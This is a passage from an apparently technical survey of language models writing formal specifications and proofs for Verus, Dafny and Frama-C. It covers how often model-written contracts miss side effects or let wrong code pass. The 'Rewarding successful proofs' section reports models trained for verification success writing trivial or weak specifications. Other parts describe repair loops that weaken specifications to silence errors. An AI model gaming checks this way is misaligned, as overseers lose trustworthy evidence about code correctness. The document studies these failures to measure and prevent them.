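The high figure comes from *VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The system takes a Rust data structure and a set of unit tests, and writes the contracts and proofs for Verus. It starts with a "view", a mathematical description of what the data structure represents. One example is a ring buffer, which stores a queue in a fixed array and wraps around at the end. In a buffer with four slots, a two-element queue might start in the last slot and continue in the first. The view describes this queue as a sequence of two elements, so the contract for adding an element can specify that it is appended to the sequence.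 Models sometimes produced a view that only listed the structure's fields, which made every later contract harder to write, so a refinement step prompts the model for a more abstract view.

The unit tests keep the contracts from becoming trivial. Verus has to prove each assertion in the tests from the contracts alone. If it can't, VeriStruct prompts the model to strengthen the postcondition of the method called just before the assertion. With OpenAI's o1, VeriStruct verified 128 of 129 functions (counting test functions) and 10 of 11 modules. The one failure was in the module for binary search tree nodes. Claude Code, a general coding agent, verified 102 functions with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, and o1 without VeriStruct's division into steps verified 52.

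The low figure is from DafnyComp, a benchmark described in the September 2025 preprint *Local Success Does Not Compose*. Xu, Li and colleagues built its programs by chaining together two to five functions from programming puzzles, feeding each function's output into the next. They deleted the contracts, including the clauses about reading and writing memory, but left the loop invariants and assertions in place. A model had to write contracts strong enough for the whole program to verify. The preprint reports an average success rate of 3.69% after eight attempts, although the results it lists for the 13 models average about 1.3%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 7%.

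Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) expanded the benchmark to 400 programs in the version published at the ICLR conference. The best model solved 2% of the chains, and most models solved less than 1%.

In a typical failure, the model omitted the postcondition that a function adding up the digits of a number returns at least 0. The omission did not affect that function, but the next one required a non-negative input, and this precondition could not be proved. In the preprint's analysis, 39% of failures came from contracts that break in this way when functions are combined.

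Some of the drop from single functions is expected because every function in a program must verify. Models verified about 58% of tasks on an earlier single-function benchmark. If each of a program's three functions had that chance independently, all three would verify only about 20% of the time. The functions in DafnyComp were also chosen for their complexity, which may explain more of the drop. But the results are far below 20%, so writing contracts that fit together seems to have been an additional difficulty for these models.

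The preprint goes further and attributes the result to a fundamental limit of the models' architecture. The experiment can't show that, because it gave the models repeated attempts but no verifier errors to learn from, and Faria and colleagues' results show how much difference such feedback makes. The models tested are also old, and newer ones have improved rapidly on DafnyBench, where a model only has to restore missing hints in existing programs. As *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes, that benchmark doesn't fully test specification repair, so the progress may not carry over completely. There don't seem to be any published DafnyComp scores for late-2026 models.

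### A doubly linked list without assumptions

Doubly linked lists are hard to verify because each node links to both of its neighbors, and whether those links are right depends on the rest of the chain. Antoneac and colleagues worked on the index-based kind described earlier. They measured progress by counting `assume` statements, each of which makes Verus accept a fact without proof.

Claude wrote a specification with twelve structural conditions for the list's eight operations, and its proof began with 75 such statements. Stating explicitly that the chain has no cycles and adding five lemmas removed 17. Another 44 disappeared when the agent recorded facts about the list before the next change to the list made Verus drop them. Supplying concrete examples for claims that something exists removed three more. The last 11 all depended on proving that the node reached after k links is also element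 k of the abstract sequence. The agent spent a couple of hours reasoning, and a person had to point out things it had missed.

The researchers then turned what they had learned into a "skill", a folder of instructions, proof patterns and common mistakes that an agent reads before it starts. They tried it with several agents.

| List | Agent | `assume` statements | Unproved lemmas (axioms) | Lines of code | Minutes |
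|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array with indices | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 | 612 | 10 |
| Array with indices | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 | 1,122 | 20 |
| Array with indices | Claude 4.8 Max, asked for a full proof | 0 | 0 | 2,259 | 50 |
| Array with indices | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 1,539 | 40 |
| Rust's standard library | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 485 | 10 |
| SlotMap (key-value store) | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 762 | 10 |

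Claude 4.8 Max twice produced a proof with no assumptions, so 11 was not a hard limit. These results aren't quite comparable with the earlier drop from 75 to 11, because agents using the skill had a different target. They mainly had to prove that the chain is valid, meaning that each end of the list is reachable from the other.

The two complete proofs also differ in what they guarantee. The longer one guarantees little about order beyond which nodes are in the list and which come first and last. If a program inserts 7 after the 3 in the list 3, 5, 8, the result should be 3, 7, 5, 8, but 3, 5, 7, 8 has the same members and ends. The shorter proof records the exact order in an extra sequence used only for verification, so its contracts can exclude the wrong result. Counting assumptions shows how much of a specification has been proved, but a weaker specification is easier to prove completely.

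The standard library's list is the only one in the table that uses real heap pointers. It has no `assume` statements, but Claude treated all operations that touch pointers as axioms. As Antoneac and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of verification can't find a bug in the list's code. But the axioms don't show that Claude was unable to prove more. The skill's instructions are to use axioms for unsafe code, because the researchers consider Verus's support for it incomplete.

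### Why the rates can't be ranked

These experiments use different verifiers and differ in almost everything else, so ranking their results doesn't show that Verus is easy for models and VeriFast is hard.

| Experiment | The model receives | Feedback from the verifier | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | C code and a fuller contract | None | 44% of functions |
| Faria and colleagues | Dafny code, descriptions and tests | Up to eight rounds of repair | 98% of programs |
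| Yang and colleagues | Contracts, code and lemma statements in Rust | Unlimited runs of Verus | 94% of functions and lemmas |
| Sun and colleagues | Rust code and tests | Up to five rounds of repair | 99% of functions |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | Dafny code without contracts | None | 2% of chained programs |

Success rates can depend on the unit counted. VeriStruct succeeded on 99% of functions but 91% of modules, because one failed function makes the whole module count as a failure. Budgets also differ. Fan and colleagues paid $233 for 909 outputs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 26 cents each, whereas Yang and colleagues spent an average of $13.65 per task on Opus 4.5, and more than $500 on one proof that failed.

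Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable. When Yang and colleagues ran different models with the same kind of coding agent, success rates ranged from 17% for o4-mini to 94% for Opus 4.5. This difference is larger than the gap between most of the experiments in the table, so a low rate may be due almost entirely to the use of an old model.

The experiments also differ in how much pointer reasoning they require, and the high rates are the least informative about that skill. Faria and colleagues' programs mostly use arrays and sequences, and Rust's type system handles much of the ownership in the Verus tasks. Of the experiments in the table, only the VeriFast study consistently required models to account for every piece of heap in C, and it used the weakest set-up, with older models and a single attempt. Testing a late-2026 model on the same functions, with fixed contracts and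 unlimited runs of VeriFast, would show much more about how well models write heap proofs than any of these rates do.

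## How often do model-written specifications get side effects wrong?

Researchers usually judge a model-written specification by how much of it a verifier can prove, and by that measure recent results are good. *AutoACSL* (2026) presents a tool that uses Gemini 3.0 to write ACSL contracts for C code. The tool produced verifiable specifications for 98% of 604 programs, and Frama-C fully proved 96% of them. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* that Frama-C proved on average about 82% of the obligations from GPT-5.2's annotations and about 94% of those from DeepSeek-V3.2's.

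These figures don't show whether the contracts limit what the functions may change. *SpecAgent* (2026) makes the general point that a successful proof alone doesn't establish a specification's quality. The October 2026 AutoFraming study by Zhou and colleagues, the source of the `parse_value` example, seems to be the only one that has directly measured the difference between the two for frame conditions.

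### Three checks

Zhou and colleagues call a frame error-free if it passes three checks in Frama-C:

- The WP plug-in doesn't warn that an `assigns` clause is missing or incomplete.
- WP proves every obligation that comes from an `assigns` clause, including those for loops, within 30 seconds each.
- The Eva plug-in finds no mismatch between the data dependences in the contract and those in the code.

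For a function that copies `*src` to `*dest`, a contract without an `assigns` clause triggers the warning. With `assigns \nothing`, the proof fails because the function writes to `*dest`. The clause `assigns *dest \from \nothing` allows the write but wrongly specifies that the new value doesn't depend on any input, so Eva should report a mismatch.

The researchers applied these checks to 51 small teaching programs and to 84 functions from nine real C programs, including a scheduler for embedded systems, parts of the Contiki operating system, an encryption module and a parser for security certificates. They compared AutoFraming with Preguss and, on the teaching programs, with AutoSpec, an older tool from *Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models using Static Analysis* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2024).

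| Functions | Tool | Warning | Failed proof or mismatch | Error-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 real-world | Preguss | 51 | 5 | 28 (33.3%) |
| | AutoFraming with GPT-5.2 | 2 | 5 | 77 (91.7%) |
| | AutoFraming with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 78 (92.9%) |
| 51 teaching | AutoSpec | 28 | 0 | 23 (45.1%) |
| | Preguss | 10 | 0 | 41 (80.4%) |
| | AutoFraming with GPT-5.2 | 1 | 2 | 48 (94.1%) |
| | AutoFraming with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 49 (96.1%) |

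### Many proofs, few complete frames

On the 84 real-world functions, Frama-C proved 94.0% of the 1,378 obligations from Preguss's contracts, yet only a third of the frames were error-free.

The gap comes mostly from missing or incomplete clauses, which affected 51 functions. A missing clause creates no obligation that could fail. Only five other functions failed a proof or dependence check, so random failures across obligations don't explain the gap, though they could have produced one. With about 16 obligations per function, a random 6% failure rate would leave only about 36% of functions with no failed obligation.

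A score based on the share of proved obligations can therefore be higher when a contract omits its frame. Suppose a contract without a frame has ten obligations, all proved. If someone adds a correct `assigns` clause and the solver times out on the new obligation, the score falls from 100% to 91%.

Preguss and AutoSpec both delete generated clauses that they can't prove. Preguss, introduced in Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), *A Tale of 1001 LoC*, makes an exception for preconditions, which it checks later where the function is called. A tool can't keep unproved loop invariants, because an invariant of "false" would make everything inside the loop provable. But both tools also end up with a missing `assigns` clause whenever the one they generate is wrong, or is correct but too hard to prove. This probably explains why AutoSpec has 28 warnings and no failed proofs.

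The tools also have other goals. Preguss tries to prove that a program has no runtime errors, such as division by zero or an invalid memory access. A static analyser lists the places where an error might occur, and the model writes whatever the verifier needs to rule each one out, which sometimes includes a frame. In one example, a loop searches an array, and WP can't prove that the accesses are valid because it assumes that the loop might change the array's address. Adding `loop assigns i` fixes this. Preguss can meet its goal without a frame if no such proof depends on one.

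For a function that returns the largest element of an array, Wang and colleagues print a contract with a single precondition and nothing else. It requires the array to be non-empty and readable, which is enough to prove that the function never reads outside the array. With runtime checks on, the contract also gives some protection against the erasing `max_seq` from an earlier section, because the verifier would have to prove that the array is writable. But a version that set a global variable to 0 would pass. A caller also can't rely on the array being unchanged after the call, because a contract without an `assigns` clause places no restrictions on what the function may modify, as a post on the Frama-C mailing list explains.

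Wang and colleagues aimed for minimal contracts, so they rejected completeness as a measure of Preguss. The tool did well at its own task, finding six confirmed errors in a spacecraft control system and reducing the number of specifications that experts had to write or correct by more than 80% on three real programs. The 33.3% shows that contracts written for one purpose are often unfit for another, such as providing evidence about side effects.

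AutoSpec's main example has the same limitation. Wen and colleagues print a handwritten contract for bubble sort to show the kind of specification the tool should generate. It requires a valid array and guarantees that the elements end up in ascending order, which is all the program's final assertion needs. The function's contract has no `assigns` clause, so it doesn't restrict writes to other memory. It also doesn't require the result to contain the original elements, so filling the array with zeros would satisfy it.

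### Fixing the frame before the model writes

AutoFraming takes the decision about the frame away from the language model. A program analysis works out what the function reads and writes, fixed rules turn the result into ACSL clauses, and the model has to build the rest of the contract around them. Here is how this would work for an invented function:

```
scale(src, dst, n, k):
  for i from 0 to n-1:  dst[i] = k * src[i]
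```

AutoFraming first builds a code property graph, which combines the program's syntax, the order in which statements can run, and the ways in which values influence one another. From this graph it extracts:

- **The memory visible to the caller.** The function uses `src`, `dst`, `n` and `k`. The loop's bounds show that it accesses elements 0 to n−1 of both arrays.
- **The write set.** This is `dst[0..n-1]`. If the function wrote through a local copy of the pointer, the analysis would trace the write back to `dst`.
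- **The pairs of pointers that can interfere.** `dst` and `src` are such a pair, because the function writes through one and uses data from the other to compute what it writes. Pointers to clearly different types, such as `int` and `double`, don't count unless the code contains casts or similar operations.
- **The data dependences.** The new values depend on `src` and `k`, and also on `n`, which determines whether an element is written at all.

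The rules then produce the frame:

```
requires \separated(dst + (0..n-1), src + (0..n-1));
assigns  dst[0..n-1] \from src[0..n-1], n, k;
```

The model adds what Frama-C needs to check these clauses, such as preconditions that the arrays are valid, loop invariants, and a `loop assigns` clause. It may also add postconditions. If verification fails, the model gets the error messages and proposes a new contract. AutoFraming accepts the proposal only if it keeps or strengthens the locked clauses, doesn't omit an `assigns` clause or hide a write, and lets Frama-C prove at least one more obligation without losing any already proved. These rules prevent the model from weakening the frame to make a proof succeed.

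AutoFraming works from the bottom of the program upwards, so that when it reaches a function, the functions it calls already have verified contracts.

The separation clause for `scale` is stricter than necessary. It forbids calling `scale(a, a, n, 2)` to double an array in place, which would work because the function reads each element just before overwriting it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their frames can exclude valid calls, and their checks don't count such exclusions as errors.

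### What the model contributed

To find out which part of the method matters, the researchers removed parts of it and reran it on the 84 real-world functions.

| Version | Error-free frames |
|---|---|
| Full method | 78 |
| Analysis results given to the model, but no locked frame | 54 |
| Repair by the model only | 53 |
| Locked frame, but no analysis results | 48 |

Giving the model the analysis results helped with only one more function than repair alone. Nearly all the benefit came from turning those results into fixed clauses. Locking a frame without the analysis did worse than leaving the model unconstrained, perhaps because the repair step then had to preserve an incorrect frame.

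Even so, the model accounts for a good part of the improvement over Preguss. When Zhou and colleagues asked a model to repair Preguss's contracts, without AutoFraming's rules, the number of error-free frames rose from 28 to 52. With AutoFraming it rose to 80. Almost half of the gain therefore came from having a model work on the frames at all. (On the teaching programs, the same kind of repair reduced Preguss's total from 41 to 39, so this doesn't always help.)

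The clauses AutoFraming added when repairing Preguss's contracts also increased the number of proof obligations from 1,378 to 1,687. Frama-C proved 96.8% of the 1,687, which is no lower than the rate before the repair.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer among the strongest models. Without the analysis, a late-2026 model could probably solve more than the 53 functions solved by repair alone, but nobody seems to have repeated the test.

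### Typical errors

Without the full method, the models made several kinds of mistakes:

- For `_parse_arc`, which writes two outputs, the contract had `assigns \nothing`.
- For a function that prepares encryption keys, the contract listed `round_keys[0..10]` when the correct write set was `round_keys[0..10][0..15]`. The model had left out the array's second dimension.
- Several contracts left out `\result`, the function's return value. One was for `list_head`.
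- Some contracts named the right location but not its source, as in `assigns *dest` without `\from *src`.
- Two parser functions had the right write set but too weak a separation clause, so the frame couldn't be proved.

The `_parse_arc` error looks the worst, since a caller who trusted the contract would assume that both outputs still had their old values. But it is also among the easiest to catch, because the function writes outside its declared write set and the proof fails. If the contract had instead allowed `_parse_arc` to write to ten locations it never touches, the proof could have succeeded.

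Some of AutoFraming's failures occurred even though the frame was correct. `memb_alloc` writes to an array whose length is stored in a field that can change, which WP couldn't handle. For `set_iv`, the analysis gave the write set as `iv[0..15]`. Gemini kept it, and the proof succeeded immediately. GPT-5.2 split it into four parts that cover the same 16 elements, and WP timed out. The error-free rate counts `memb_alloc` and GPT-5.2's version of `set_iv` as errors, so it is not an exact measure of how many frames were correct.

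### What an error-free frame leaves open

The rates also depend on what the checks look for, and the comparison with Preguss probably overstates the difference in practice.

Of Preguss's 56 failures on the real-world functions, 51 are warnings that Frama-C itself raises. A developer who reads the output would see them, but an automatic pipeline that records only the share of proved obligations would miss them. Some of the 51 contracts may have had a frame, because WP also treats a clause as incomplete if it isn't precise enough for the assumptions its memory models need, according to Frama-C's developer documentation. Zhou and colleagues don't separate these contracts from those with no frame. AutoFraming rejects contracts without an `assigns` clause as it works, so it is designed to pass the check that Preguss usually fails.

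The results also vary widely between programs. Preguss produced error-free frames for eight of ten functions in one Contiki timer module and none of ten in another. Eighteen of its 28 successes came from two of the nine programs. A different selection of C code could easily have given a rate far from 33.3%.

More seriously, a frame can pass all three checks and still be too broad. A comment in Frama-C's source code describes `assigns` and `\from` clauses as over-approximations, which must cover every write and dependence but may include more. On the Frama-C mailing list, a user shows a function that sets n array elements to 0, with the write set `a[0..n]` instead of `a[0..n-1]`. Frama-C proves every obligation, even though the extra element is outside the memory that the precondition guarantees to be valid. The reply explains that this is normal because the function never writes outside the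 listed range.

The checks also don't test directly whether a separation clause is missing. Suppose the contract for `parse_value` had the correct `assigns` and `\from` clauses but no `\separated` clause. The function would still write only to `*eaten`, and the value would still come only from the buffer, so the contract would probably count as error-free even though it would allow the overlapping call that returns 6 instead of 8. AutoFraming's own rules add the clause, but the measurement doesn't count this in its favor.

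Most importantly, AutoFraming takes the frame from the code, so an unwanted write becomes part of the write set. Rivera and Meyer discussed the same objection to their own inferred frames. The 92.9% therefore measures how often the tool can describe what C functions do in a form that Frama-C accepts. The study had no independent statement of the intended side effects, so the figure doesn't show how often the descriptions match them.

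### Linked structures

The 84 functions don't include the kind of code that makes heap verification hardest. Zhou and colleagues excluded functions whose frames need a user-defined inductive predicate, which is a recursive definition such as "every node reachable from p". This would exclude `incr_list` from an earlier section, because its write set contains one field of every reachable node.

They excluded these functions because such a proof depends on the quality of a handwritten predicate, which is a separate problem from finding the frame. Only 3.3% of Preguss's frames were error-free on the excluded functions, compared with about one in three on the functions they kept. They don't report a result for AutoFraming on the excluded functions, and they list recursive data structures as future work.

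Preguss's own evaluation points to the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues tried it on the kernel of Atomthreads, the embedded scheduler, which manages its tasks in linked lists. Preguss proved 78.1% of the checks, its lowest rate among the four real programs. The experts then tried to finish the verification by hand but couldn't within five person-days, mainly because of the linked lists.

The high rates for frames apply to functions whose write set a programmer can describe with named variables, fields and array ranges. The only published figure for lists and trees in C appears to be 3.3%, and it comes from a tool that wasn't designed to write their frames.

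### Dafny, Java and Rust

Other specification languages don't seem to have comparable measurements. For example, no published study appears to report how often models get Dafny's `modifies` clauses wrong. Xu and colleagues mention inconsistent `reads` and `modifies` clauses as one cause of failure on DafnyComp, but count these together with other contract errors.

There doesn't seem to be an error rate for JML `assignable` clauses either. The Verus experiments described earlier count completed proofs and verified functions, so their results don't show how often a model-written specification omits the condition that a field keeps its value.

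The C figures can't fill this gap, because the same omission has different effects in different languages. Most of Preguss's failures involve a missing or incomplete clause. Dafny treats a missing `modifies` clause as an empty write set, so an undetected error there is more likely to be a clause that is too broad, which the AutoFraming checks don't measure. In Verus, the specification would omit an equation for a preserved field, and there is no clause whose absence could trigger a warning.

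How much a frame error matters also depends on where it occurs. *Next Steps in LLM-Supported Java Verification* (2025) describes a safe way to use models with the Java verifier KeY. A person writes the contract for a main method, and the model writes the contracts for its helper methods. A bad frame for a helper may make a proof fail. But if the proofs for the main method and its helpers all succeed, the main method meets the person's contract even if a helper's contract is flawed.

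The AutoFraming study weights every function equally, whether it is an internal helper or one that other programs call directly. A bad frame on a helper mostly wastes effort, provided that a person has written a good contract higher in the call chain. But when a function is at the edge of a system, its contract is the only statement of what it may change, so no later proof will reveal that the frame is too broad.

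## How often does wrong code pass because the specification is wrong?

A contract can allow more than its author intended if its frame is too broad or its postcondition is wrong. Researchers have measured wrong postconditions more often. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines a formal specification as faithful if it permits exactly the input-output pairs that the English requirement permits.

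A verifier can accept wrong code when the specification permits too much, and can fail to verify correct code when it permits too little. An overly strict precondition can also let wrong code through, because it excludes some inputs from the proof.

The benchmark in *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) includes 182 Dafny examples in which the contract disagrees with the requirement. Dafny verifies all 182, as the benchmark's design required, so the result doesn't show how often such mismatches occur in practice.

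### Contracts taken from the code

Suppose a function should return the absolute value of x, but the programmer has made a mistake:

```
if x > 0 then y := x else y := x
```

For −3 it returns −3. A model that sees only this code and describes it accurately will write `ensures y == x`, and Dafny will prove it. As with frames inferred from code, the proof would succeed whether the code was right or wrong, so it shows only that the description matches the code. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) therefore warns against assuming that an assertion holds for the AI-written code it is meant to check. A tool that revises a contract until the proof succeeds relies on this assumption.

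In practice, code often contains hints about its purpose. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave this faulty function to a small model they had trained to write Dafny contracts. The model's contract required y to be at least 0 and equal to x or −x, probably because the function was called `Abs`, and Dafny rejected the code.

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, removed such clues by renaming every Java method `solve`. They collected 14,936 contracts that OpenJML had verified, nearly all written by language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. One contract, for a method that swaps upper and lower case, required a lowercase letter to become a capital letter, but not necessarily the matching one, so a method that turned every lowercase letter into Q would have passed.

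### 903 wrong programs

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built Preguss) tests how often wrong code passes. It uses 1,403 C programs, averaging 33 lines, from 500 programming-contest problems. Of the programs, 500 are correct and 903 are incorrect submissions by human contestants.

The model received the English requirement and the code, with no hint that the code might be wrong, and wrote an ACSL specification including the loop invariants. Frama-C then tried to prove that the code met the specification. If the specifications were faithful to the requirements, all 903 proofs should fail.

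Among the syntactically valid specifications, Frama-C accepted the wrong program in 83 of 490 cases for GPT-5.4-mini (16.9%), 69 of 513 for DeepSeek-v4-pro (13.5%) and 33 of 727 for GPT-5.5 (4.5%). This is what happened to all 903 programs:

| Outcome | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification not valid ACSL | 413 | 390 | 176 |
| Program accepted, specification copied the bug | 48 | 36 | 27 |
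| Program accepted, specification too weak | 35 | 33 | 6 |
| Program rejected, but the specification allows most of its wrong results | 103 | 109 | 156 |
| Program rejected, specification judged faithful | 222 | 219 | 235 |
| Could not be classified | 82 | 116 | 303 |

The 4.5% makes GPT-5.5 look fairly safe, but Frama-C also rejected most of the correct programs. Someone who relies on a verifier usually wants to know how likely a program is to be wrong once it has passed. That can be worked out from the study's counts:

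| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Wrong programs that passed (of 903) | Share of passes that were wrong | The same share if half of all programs were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 53% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 47% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 21% | 13% |

With GPT-5.4-mini, more than half of the programs that Frama-C "proved correct" were wrong.

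HoarePrompt, an informal method in which a model reasons about a program's states in plain English without proving anything, did better than formal specifications. On 200 of the 500 problems, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 recognised 87.5% of the correct programs and passed 6.4% of the wrong ones, so a correct program was about 14 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. For GPT-5.5's formal specifications, on all 500 problems, the ratio was only about seven. A completed proof was weaker evidence of correctness than the model's informal judgement, because the same model had written the specification used in the proof.

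Wrong programs passed most often when they were simple. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 29 of 67 wrong programs without branches or loops passed, but only 4 of 114 with nested loops did. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the specifications for nested loops were better, because Frama-C also couldn't complete any proofs from this model's specifications for correct programs with nested loops.

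This suggests that false acceptances could become more common as models get better at proofs. Some of the rejected programs whose specifications allow most of their wrong results may have failed verification only because a loop invariant was missing. If a model supplied that invariant, the verifier would falsely accept the program.

### Weak and copied specifications

The faulty absolute-value function shows the difference between the two kinds of false acceptance. A weak specification might require that y equal x or −x. When x is −3, it allows both the right answer, 3, and the wrong one, −3. A specification copied from the code requires that y equal x, so it allows only −3, the wrong answer.

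If someone later corrects the function, it still satisfies the weak specification but violates the copied one, so the correction looks like a new bug. A copied specification is also harder to spot, because it defines the result for every input and so looks complete. It can even do well in mutation tests, which check whether small changes to the code make the proof fail.

Wang and colleagues separated the two kinds by running each program on up to 40 contest tests while E-ACSL, another Frama-C plug-in, checked the specification. They called a specification weak if it accepted at least 60% of the runs with wrong results and rejected at most 10% of the runs with right results. They labelled the other accepted cases "misled", meaning the specification had followed the faulty code.

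This automatic split is hard to interpret. If Frama-C's proof of the program is correct, a run can normally violate the specification only when its input violates the precondition. A specification that copied a wrong formula and allowed every input would therefore accept all the wrong runs, and the rule would classify it as weak. The researchers' manual classification is better evidence. In a sample of 50 specifications per model, they judged 48 to be misled and 27 to be weak. Copying therefore seems more common than weakness, though the exact proportion is uncertain.

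One reason for copying is that a specification close to the code is easier to prove. For the correct programs, Frama-C completed 341 of 1,500 proofs when the models received only the code, 277 when they also received the requirement, and 139 when they received the requirement and the function's signature but not its body.

One of the problems asks for the number of cells in a rhombus of order n. The requirement defines the shape step by step: order 1 is a single cell, and each further order adds all the neighbouring cells. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1, which is correct. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 used this formula as the postcondition, and the proof succeeded at once. When it also had the requirement, it defined the count recursively:

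rc(1) = 1, and rc(n) = rc(n − 1) + 4(n − 1).

Proving that the formula always gives the same number as this definition requires induction, which Frama-C's automatic provers couldn't do. The recursive specification is more useful because it comes from the requirement and can expose a wrong formula. But a pipeline that keeps whichever specification verifies would keep the one that copies the formula.

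### Why only a quarter were faithful

For each model, only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs received a specification that the study judged faithful. GPT-5.5 wrote far more valid ACSL than GPT-5.4-mini but only 13 more faithful specifications. Most of its additional valid specifications were in the unclassified group. GPT-5.5 tends to define auxiliary predicates and axioms, which E-ACSL often can't execute, so some of these 303 specifications may well be faithful.

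The automatic rule for labelling a specification faithful is rough. The specification had to make the proof fail and reject more than 40% of the runs with wrong results. It didn't have to accept the runs with right results, so a postcondition that no output can satisfy would qualify. But when the researchers read a sample by hand, they judged 41 specifications faithful, compared with 29 under the automatic rule. For GPT-5.5, the count by hand was about twice as high, so the true share for that model is probably above a quarter.

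The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning to get concise answers, which probably hurt performance on a task that requires comparing a text with a program line by line. Stronger models have appeared since, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them.

### What repair rounds did

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent copying with a procedure called RULER. The model first works out the expected preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone. It then receives the code, writes a full specification and uses Frama-C's messages to revise it in up to three rounds. After each round, a model acting as judge decides whether to continue. The judge may stop even if the proof has failed, since the proof should fail when the program is wrong.

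| | Basic prompt | Requirement first | Requirement first, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs verified (of 1,500) | 277 | 248 | 364 |
| Wrong programs with a faithful specification (of 2,709) | 676 | 680 | 799 |

Starting from the requirement made almost no difference for wrong programs. Repair helped overall, but not with GPT-5.5, whose valid specifications rose from 727 to 846 during repair while its faithful ones fell from 256 to 251. Its results were best after one round and then declined. For the three models combined, the numbers of weak and misled specifications didn't consistently fall.

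A failed proof of a correct program usually means that the specification is missing something, which should be added. But if the program is wrong, a faithful specification can't be proved, and the only way to remove the error message without changing the code is to make the specification less faithful. For the absolute-value function, the verifier would report that it can't prove y ≥ 0, and deleting that line from the specification would remove the message.

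### Specifications written without the code

A model that writes a specification without seeing the code can't copy the code's bugs into it. Agarwal and colleagues tested this approach in May 2026 on 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. An agent received each problem in English, with no program to verify, and wrote two Verus predicates, one for valid inputs and one for correct outputs. The researchers compiled the predicates into ordinary Rust and ran them on test cases. Many of these came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. A specification counted as correct only if it accepted every valid case and rejected every invalid one.

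Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if only the valid cases had counted, so about 109 of its specifications accepted every valid case but also at least one invalid one.

In one problem, a program must divide all the integers from l to r, where r − l is always odd, into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition required only that at least one number in each pair be odd. This condition is necessary but not enough, because it accepts the pair (3, 6), whose greatest common divisor is 3.

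A plausible wrong program would meet this postcondition for every input. Suppose it pairs the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. Each pair adds up to l + r, which is odd, so its two numbers are never both even. For the integers from 3 to 6, the program returns (3, 6) and (4, 5). A correct answer is (3, 4) and (5, 6).

In another problem, the program must choose four sticks that form the best rectangle by a given measure. GPT-5.3-Codex defined a helper function to compare two rectangles but never used it in the postcondition, so the specification accepted any rectangle the sticks could form.

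The model could often solve the problems it had specified wrongly. It wrote a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 such problems that the researchers could check. It was also unreliable at judging its own specifications when asked, and approved 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

A wrong program can pass if the postcondition accepts wrong outputs or the precondition excludes valid inputs. These scores also include preconditions that accept invalid inputs, which don't let wrong programs through but make proofs harder because the program must handle more cases. Tests can miss errors, so some of the specifications that passed may still be unfaithful.

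### Rewarding successful proofs

A model trained to produce specifications that verify may learn to write weak ones. Yan and colleagues observed this in July 2025 with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received Dafny code without a specification and had to write one. At first, the training rewarded only valid syntax and successful verification.

Under this reward, the largest model's specifications verified for 92.6% of the test programs, but only 37.3% were at least as strong as a reference specification written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training raised the smallest model's verification rate from 33.6% to 92.8%, but its share of specifications at least as strong as the reference rose only from 18.0% to 20.7%. Some postconditions, such as `"abc" == "abc"`, were true of any program. When the researchers added a reward for matching or exceeding the reference, the largest model's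 verification rate dropped to 85.9%, but its share of specifications that did so rose to 55.3%.

They then analysed 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty were weak specifications, 51 could not be verified, and 4 were trivial, such as `ensures true`. A filter for trivial postconditions would have caught very few of the specifications that were too permissive. The 60 include some cases in which the comparison with the reference produced an error, so the number of weak specifications may be lower. These counts also cover only failures, not all outputs. The study compared specifications with a reference and didn't plant bugs in the code, so it shows how permissive the specifications were, but not how often wrong code passed.

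### What these rates mean for side effects

None of these studies measured whether a specification forbids unwanted changes to a function's arguments. Wang and colleagues rewrote their contest programs so that every result is a return value, and replaced pointers with arrays of a stated length. The resulting programs have little heap structure. The tests compare only the returned values, so a program that returned the right number but overwrote its input array would count as correct.

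The other studies leave out side effects in different ways. Agarwal and colleagues' predicates relate one input value to one output value, so they can't describe changes to the input. Misu and colleagues excluded methods that return nothing, many of which exist mainly for their side effects. The reward that Yan and colleagues used compares preconditions and postconditions but not `modifies` clauses, so a model could widen a method's write set without penalty. Amster and colleagues dropped four contracts in which only framing clauses such as `modifies s` remained because they considered that these guarantee nothing, although such clauses are what limit side effects.

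If the researchers had also checked the same programs for unwanted writes, they could only have found more false acceptances. But neither the 4.5% nor the 16.9% can be converted into a rate for heap code, because heap proofs fail more often, which would lower the rate, while frame errors like those in the previous section would raise it.

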